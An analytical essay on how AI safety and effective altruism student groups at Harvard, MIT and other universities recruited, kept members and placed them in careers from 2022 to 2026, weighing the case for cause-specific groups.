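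The organisers thought their recruitment had worked because they emphasised how technically interesting alignment is and reached students through their own networks. They advertised to advanced mathematics and computer science classes, and asked well-connected students to message their friends. All but one of the people leading the reading groups had done research on alignment, and most were doctoral students. The organisers extended a seven-week curriculum to ten weeks of two-hour meetings so that participants could do the reading during the meetings. If a reading went badly in the sections that met early in the week, the organisers tried to replace it before the later sections met. They sometimes gave sections different readings and compared the responses.

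More than a dozen organisers each contributed over ten hours a week, and several worked on the groups almost full-time. If a dozen people kept up ten hours a week for three months, they put in about 1,500 hours. They spent that time running an office, retreats and research projects as well as the introductory course. The organisers warned smaller groups that they would not have this capacity, and a group run by three students between classes could not expect the same results from copying the curriculum.

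The organisers admitted two main failures. First, MIT's programmes lost many more people than Harvard's. The organisers thought this might be because MIT's programmes started later, had no office and attracted fewer groups of friends, or because MIT students disliked reading groups. Second, introductory teaching left too little time for other work. The organisers had meant to spend more time on engineering skills and research, but so many strong candidates applied that they put most of their effort into the introductory course. Experienced members had little to do besides the weekly meetings and retreats. Most could not lead an introductory section because the organisers required so much research experience. Student groups that want committed members often face this problem, since beginners are numerous and easier to plan for.

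The organisers wanted the next version of the course to reach the technical material sooner. Many participants had named interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, as their favourite topic, but the course didn't cover it until the seventh and eighth weeks, after many others had left. The people who stayed that long may have been the ones most likely to enjoy it, so covering it earlier might not have kept the others.

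Replying to a question from the University of Southern California's group, an organiser also said that advertising a course on AI attracts people who are excited about AI but care little about safety, and that many applicants to the research programme had seemed to be like this. The organiser advised groups with that problem to begin with the safety material, so that people uninterested in safety could leave before learning the technical content. Both pieces of advice make sense, but they are hard to follow together, because putting the most popular technical topics first might improve attendance by keeping the people the organisers did not want to train.

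The Harvard Crimson reported that by March 2023 HAIST had 35 members from Harvard and MIT, including Casper, now a graduate student at MIT, and roughly 50 other students in its fellowship. The core membership had therefore roughly doubled in about nine months, which is good growth for a student group but much less dramatic than the 230 applications.

### The case for cause-specific groups

Kuhan Jeyapragasan had helped run MAIA and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, which supported both student groups. He had earlier run Stanford's EA group, so he could compare EA and AI safety organising from experience. The Initiative was recruiting full-time staff by December 2022, when it published *Announcing the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2022). Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative AI Safety Field Building* records a $387,741 grant for the Initiative's outreach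 and education, including the student groups.

In June 2023, Jeyapragasan argued in *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* that people who could do well at either effective altruism community building (CB) or building AI safety groups would generally achieve more by doing the latter. The argument assumed that reducing existential risk from AI was probably the most effective way to do good. Readers who gave more weight to global poverty or animal welfare would have little reason to accept the conclusion.

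The main evidence came from MIT, where AI safety programmes had received about five times as many applications as EA programmes after similar amounts of outreach. The gap was wider among applicants with relevant backgrounds. Around two dozen students with top results in international competitions or significant research experience had taken part in the AI safety activities, but very few in the EA ones. Jeyapragasan thought the pattern was roughly the same at Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge, with slightly smaller ratios, and called the evidence anecdotal.

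Jeyapragasan also expected a group with a specific subject to teach its members more. Professors and graduate students were more willing to take part, and student organisers learned things they could later use in research or policy jobs. Members would still meet many EA ideas, because anyone trying to reduce AI risk has to decide which work matters most. In Jeyapragasan's experience, many people working full-time on existential risk from AI were not motivated mainly by impartial altruism, so there was little reason to recruit only by appealing to it.

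Another reason for a separate group was that organisers' salaries, rented offices and workshops at large venues look odd when paid for in the name of altruism. Jeyapragasan thought some of this spending would be more acceptable in an AI safety group and would do less damage to EA's reputation. This addresses part of Rosenfeld's worry, since students who join a technical research group may be less surprised that it has an office. But the office would be no better value, and the money could still come from the same funder.

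Five times as many applications is a large difference, but many applicants never become regular participants. Suppose an AI safety course attracts 200 applicants and an EA course 40, and both admit everyone. If the AI safety course keeps people at the rate of the fall 2022 course and the EA course keeps them at Arete's rate, about 92 and 38 remain, and the ratio falls from five to one to less than two and a half to one. It would fall further if some of the remaining EA students later chose AI safety, and rise if most of them chose something else. By June 2023, neither Harvard nor MIT had run the AI safety courses long enough to count the careers that resulted.

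HAIST's origins also complicate the comparison, because its first members came largely from a list that existential-risk outreach and Arete had helped to create. Their recruitment therefore does not show what an AI safety group can achieve without that preparation. The hundreds of applicants that fall are better evidence, because the organisers had recruited well beyond that list, through class websites, departmental mailing lists and groups of friends. When Georgia Tech's EA group ran an AI safety course in spring 2022, about 30 of the 33 participants had not previously engaged with the group. A commenter from Carnegie Mellon also saw little overlap between students who came to AI safety events and those who came to EA events. A separate group can thus reach students whom an EA group would miss, even if it initially relies on the EA group for organisers.

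Student demand only partly explained the growth. Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023) counted AI safety groups on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe, most of them formed in the previous year and a half. The article linked them to Open Philanthropy's plan to build a pipeline of young people who would join top companies and push for change from within. MIT's two kinds of programme may have had similar outreach, as Jeyapragasan reported, but the AI safety programmes could also offer sections led by researchers and contact with people at leading AI companies.

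Jeyapragasan raised several objections to the argument. AI safety groups were young, the samples were small, and promising early signs might not lead to lasting results. Strong ethical commitments might matter more for long-term career changes than Jeyapragasan had estimated, in which case students who joined out of curiosity would be more likely to leave. Many of the people Jeyapragasan expected to have the most impact had come to EA first and moved to AI later, and might never have joined an AI safety group. By mid-2023, the subject was also getting so much public attention that student outreach might add less than it had six months earlier.

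In the comments, titotal objected to putting "all our eggs in one highly speculative basket" and asked what would become of EA if the case for AI risk looked overblown in ten years. Another commenter replied that Jeyapragasan had only proposed moving some additional resources and had said that EA groups should continue. A third pointed out that recruitment numbers were an incomplete measure, because people who join EA often give it much of their time and money and stay for years, and nobody yet knew whether members of AI safety groups would do the same. In *Why EA Community building*, published the same month, Gledhill (2023) welcomed the new AI safety groups but argued that general EA organising was still the right choice for a significant number of people.

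The most troubling objection was that AI safety groups might supply workers to the companies they were worried about. Jeyapragasan conceded that earlier efforts to build the field seemed to have sped up progress in AI capabilities, possibly by more than they had helped safety, but now thought a group could do good overall even if more than ten of its members went into capabilities for every one who went into safety, because so many people already worked on capabilities. One commenter guessed that the groups' actual contribution was about twenty to one in favour of safety. Other commenters doubted it. Some knew people from earlier AI safety programmes who had taken capabilities jobs because they couldn't find safety jobs or didn't want them, and one knew of recent graduates applying for both.

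## How the case for separate groups held up, 2023 to 2026

Jeyapragasan favoured AI safety groups mainly because they recruited better than EA groups. Within two months, a former president of Columbia's EA group, whom commenters called Dave, raised a different concern in *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023), about how students in the general groups came to care about AI. Dave described taking Columbia's Arete Fellowship as a freshman and soon afterwards flying to San Francisco for a conference and a retreat. Almost everyone Dave spoke to at the retreat said AI safety was the most important cause, and Dave went home believing it. Several months later, after rereading some critics of EA, Dave felt "duped".

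While he was president, Dave led a section of Arete and in the last week asked its five fellows which problem was most pressing. One named climate change, two named global health, and two named AI safety, though neither of the last two had a background in the field. Dave thought that when a student without that background finishes Arete ranking AI safety first, "something likely has gone wrong". He had similar doubts about anyone who left the course committed to a cause outside the mainstream.

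Several readers rejected this test. One asked whether people must study climate science before putting climate change first, or development economics before putting poverty first. Dave had given mainstream causes the benefit of the doubt, but this reader saw no reason to trust the process by which they became mainstream. Another commenter thought two in five was weak evidence of groupthink, and suggested it would be more useful to find out whether the fellows could explain their reasons in their own words or only repeated phrases they had heard. Dave did not report trying this.

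After the vote, Dave encouraged the two AI safety fellows to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced fellowships but did not follow up with the other three, which is more revealing than the vote itself. An organiser who does this every semester will end up with a group full of people who prioritise AI, even if the course changes nobody's mind. O'Keefe's plan to concentrate on likely core members could easily encourage the same habit. Dave believed the curriculum also filtered out some fellows, because those who liked the early weeks on charities and animals but rejected longtermism might decide that EA had no place for them. Dave also admitted to probably overestimating how much discussion leaders influenced fellows, since the keenest students may have arrived with views close to EA's.

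Columbia had borrowed Harvard's course, but one section there is weak evidence of how Harvard's sections went. An organiser at the University of Waterloo, whose group ran projects instead of introductory fellowships, suggested that the title should have been "Columbia EA Needs Fixing". But a former organiser at another university described an almost identical experience, in a club where nearly every regular member focused on AI safety. Jessica McCurdy, who led the university groups team at CEA, also took the complaint seriously. She said that CEA most often declined to support a group because its organisers agreed with EA ideas without understanding the arguments for them. CEA had interviewed organisers from many groups, so her account is stronger evidence for Dave's general worry than the five fellows' experience.

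Dave and McCurdy disagreed about retreats. Dave argued that they disable people's "epistemic immune system", because newcomers hear confident claims for days with no time to look up counterarguments. McCurdy replied, much as Levin had argued, that people rarely get time to consider big ideas and how to act on them, but wanted everyone who attended to have another community to go back to.

### Whether a separate group reasons better

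One commenter mainly suggested that AI safety should have its own movement, so that EA could ask how to do the most good without a single answer dominating. Another had come to AI safety through EA principles and objected to pushing such people outside EA. A third feared that people with different priorities would stop talking to each other.

Students who apply for a separate group's AI safety course at least know its subject, while those who sign up to learn about doing good may not expect to be steered towards AI. HAIST, now called the AI Safety Student Team (AISST), also expects applicants to its technical course to know the basics of machine learning, according to AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*. So its technical fellows should have some of the background that Dave's two lacked. The group's policy course has no such requirement.

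But a group founded to reduce risks from AI has already decided that those risks deserve its members' time. Students in its courses can examine how likely a catastrophe is, or which research would help, without asking whether they should work on malaria instead. AISST's *Our Mission* says that many experts expect AI to match humans in every domain within one or two decades, then gives reasons to believe it.

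*Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* (2023), partly a response to Dave's post, warned organisers against quoting experts selectively, for example by citing the share of researchers who expect a catastrophe without adding that experts disagree widely. It also described students who skim the reading, defer to the discussion leader and leave believing a conclusion they could not defend. It recommended reading during meetings, asking someone to summarise each argument, inviting disagreement, and no longer making persuasion the goal of a conversation. HAIST had read papers in its meetings from the start, so its members were less likely to skim, but someone would still need to choose papers by critics.

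Even a group with AI safety in its name may have members who don't share its founders' priorities. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* describes how Lucy and Josh defined the subject broadly when they set up UBC AI Safety at the University of British Columbia. Most members cared about present-day problems such as bias and misinformation, and wanted the group to discuss extinction less. Lucy and Josh later narrowed the programmes to extreme risks and advised other founders to decide on their group's scope before expanding.

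### Choosing which group to run

An organiser who thinks AI may be the most important problem has more to consider than application numbers. Someone who leads good EA discussions may not know enough to interest a machine learning professor, and an excellent EA group could produce more AI safety researchers than a mediocre AI safety group. The EA group might also find the right person to start an AI safety group, as happened at Harvard. But an organiser can learn the subject, and much of the work is making sure emails go out and meetings start on time.

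In 2023 it was also hard to compare the two kinds of group on their records. EA groups had lasted for years. The AI safety groups with good results were about a year old, and they were at top universities with talented founders and a lot of money. Nobody knew whether the students who took over would run them as well or keep the same aims. AI safety groups might also crowd out EA groups, as EA groups had crowded out almost all the campus groups of Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours. Students would then lose a place to compare causes, which they would miss if a new problem appeared or the case for working on AI safety weakened. On the other hand, many successful movements have organised around a specific problem rather than a general philosophy.

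An undergraduate club may not be the best way to build the field of AI safety. The field needs theorists and senior researchers, who are easier to find in doctoral programmes, and project managers, who might come from consulting firms. HAIST and MAIA came closer to meeting this need than most clubs because they ran research programmes and attracted graduate students. One possible compromise was for the five to fifteen universities strongest in AI to have a well-staffed AI safety group alongside an EA group for students who care deeply about doing good and want to work out how.

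Harvard now has roughly that arrangement, and the worry that its AI safety group might not last looks weaker than it did. Funding has also become more secure. In July 2025, Covarrubias and Topaz (2025) announced in *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* that Open Philanthropy was handing over its funding of AI safety student organisers to Kairos, a small organisation founded in 2024. Kairos raised $50 million in 2026 for this and its other training programmes. HAIST's first office grant went through CEA, but a new AI safety group can now get money and mentoring from an organisation that specialises in AI safety.

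### What the members went on to do

It is harder to say which kind of group leads to more careers, because Harvard's organisers have mostly published intentions, such as those of HAIST's early members and retreat attendees. AISST's website now shows the logos of organisations where members have taken full-time jobs, but doesn't give the number of members who joined each one or a total for comparison. AISST (2024) also reported that its members had released more than 24 technical papers and governance works since the start of June that year, and that undergraduates had led or substantially contributed to many of the projects. That is a lot of work for a student group and better evidence than stated intentions, though students who write papers may still choose careers in other fields. Neither Harvard group seems to have published a systematic follow-up of its former members.

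The closest available evidence comes from a survey that predates HAIST. Rose (2021), in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, analysed responses from people who were doing, or interested in, the kinds of work that longtermists prioritise, 155 of whom had had some contact with a local group. Rose gave each group points according to how much it had helped these respondents, and the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard together received 44% of the points. When Rose gave some respondents more weight than others, the share rose to 53%. Harvard's part included four separate groups, and Rose did not publish a figure for Harvard alone. The four universities' groups were also older than many others, and some respondents had founded or run the groups they credited.

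The result is still good evidence that general EA groups helped people into longtermist work before AI safety groups were common. It can't show how often they did so, because the survey left out members who had moved on to something else.

Levin's career shows how an organiser could move into AI policy. After serving as co-president of Harvard EA, Levin directed governance programmes at HAIST and MAIA and co-founded the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative. Levin now works on AI policy at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Because Levin helped run both kinds of group, this career can't be credited entirely to either. It is also easy to trace because Levin kept writing on the Forum about effective altruism and AI. A former organiser who went into banking would have little reason to keep a Forum profile up to date, so readers who judge the groups by the people they can still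 find will overestimate the groups.

Organisers elsewhere have published more. In *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*, Khire, yix and colleagues report that the group placed more than 15 members in paid fellowships or full-time roles in 2025–26, which they called "an outlier year". The group had admitted more than 150 people to its introductory courses and had 50 to 100 active members. About half of the people who started its technical course stayed to the end, compared with 85% on the policy course. HAIST and MAIA had seen much the same difference in fall 2022, so groups had apparently still not solved the problem of keeping technical students.

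Khire and colleagues thought one-on-ones were probably the tool organisers most neglected, and Flídr and Aung had told EA groups something similar years earlier. The Georgia Tech group's leaders held about four a week with new people. In their best example, an organiser met a student at a dinner and recruited him to the team within about a week. The student later became chief of staff at METR, which evaluates AI models. But the post gives only successful examples, with no count of the one-on-ones that led nowhere. The organisers also said that almost everyone who had completed a competitive fellowship, or seemed likely to stay in the field, had shown an interest in AI safety early on. The group may therefore have helped them find jobs without changing their minds about what to work on.

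About 50 people took part in the British Columbia group's programmes in its first year, and Lucy and Josh knew of about seven former participants who were now working in AI safety. The founders had originally hoped that the group would lead at least four people into the field within two years, but Josh found the result disappointing given how many students had shown interest. Seven out of 50 is a higher proportion than 15 out of 150, but the two groups counted different things, so the proportions don't show that British Columbia did better. They do suggest that whether organisers called a result an "outlier" or "disappointing" depended heavily on what they had expected.

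Lucy and Josh also asked people on their technical course how strongly they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The average score rose from 3.41 among 22 people at the first session to 3.69 among 16 at the last, and the median stayed at 3.5. Some of that increase may have come from people leaving. If the final 16 had all answered the first time and none had changed their minds, an average of about 2.7 among the six who left would explain the whole increase. Seven weeks of AI safety material changed these students' plans very little, so it is harder to believe that a couple of weeks on AI in Arete would convert many people on their own.

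Josh thought that members might see careers in AI safety as out of reach. Paid positions were scarce, some students had financial or family pressures, and Vancouver had no major AI safety organisations. Josh also said that Harvard and Berkeley could point to alumni with very good jobs in the field. If such examples encourage students to apply, they give Harvard's group an advantage that has little to do with how it runs its meetings.

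The best example in favour of general groups comes from McCurdy's former group, a general EA one. A former co-organiser sent McCurdy a list of 15 past members who were working on global catastrophic risks, some of them in influential positions in American AI policy. Another past member ran a large global health organisation, and one was a researcher at GiveWell. McCurdy acknowledged that the group had done better than the typical one. The list doesn't show how many members did something else, but it shows that a general group can supply AI safety with people while also sending some into global health, which an AI safety group would not try to do.

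These figures aren't enough to choose between the two kinds of group. The Georgia Tech and British Columbia reports cover AI safety groups without comparing them with EA groups on the same campuses, and McCurdy's list covers only an EA group. Students also move between the two kinds of group. When Lucy and Josh were looking for people to help lead their group, they asked the university's EA club, among other places.

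### The two Harvard groups in 2026

The AI safety group changed its name between March 2023, when The Harvard Crimson still called it the Harvard AI Safety Team, and March 2024, when Harvard Magazine's *Strategic Planning* (2024) used AISST. The organisers do not seem to have announced the change publicly. It is almost certainly the same group, because it kept the haist.ai web address, some of its material still uses the old name, and AISST says its introductory course began in fall 2022.

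By about May 2025, AISST had around 95 members, more than double its membership two years earlier. They came from the College and five of Harvard's graduate schools, including law and business. Members can use an office in Harvard Square at any hour and attend a weekend workshop each semester. The eight-week technical course has attracted more than a hundred applicants each semester, and the group accepts about half. AISST's *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship* gives similar figures for the policy course. In July 2026 the Harvard Law Artificial Intelligence Association was still recommending AISST's courses to law students interested in AI policy.

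HCEA still runs the seven-week Arete, open to students from every Harvard school. For fall 2025, Harvard EA scheduled the sessions on Mondays from five to seven, with about half of each meeting set aside for reading, whereas Casper's fellows had read at home. This change makes Arete look more like the early HAIST meetings. HCEA does not publish how many people apply, so outsiders can't tell whether the gap in applications Jeyapragasan saw in 2023 has grown or shrunk at Harvard.

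HCEA's newest experiment is the online summer fellowship for incoming students. Bluhm argued that these students have no ties to other clubs yet, and that organisers avoid building a group in the hectic first weeks of the semester. Yale tried this in 2025 and began the academic year with regular attendance at weekly meetings and a few summer fellows on its board. Princeton had more than 130 sign-ups for 2026, enough for 14 discussion groups. AISST also ran summer courses in 2025, online and in Boston, according to its *Summer AI safety intro fellowships in Boston and online*, but those were introductions to AI safety and not part of this trial.

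Yale's results in 2021 and 2025 give some reason for optimism. But Bluhm was encouraging other groups to copy the format, and students who volunteer for a reading course before college might have joined anyway. Summer fellows hear the arguments at home, among family and old friends, which should make disagreeing easier than it was for Dave at the retreat. By early December 2026, Harvard's organisers did not appear to have published how many people took their summer course or how many were still coming in the autumn.
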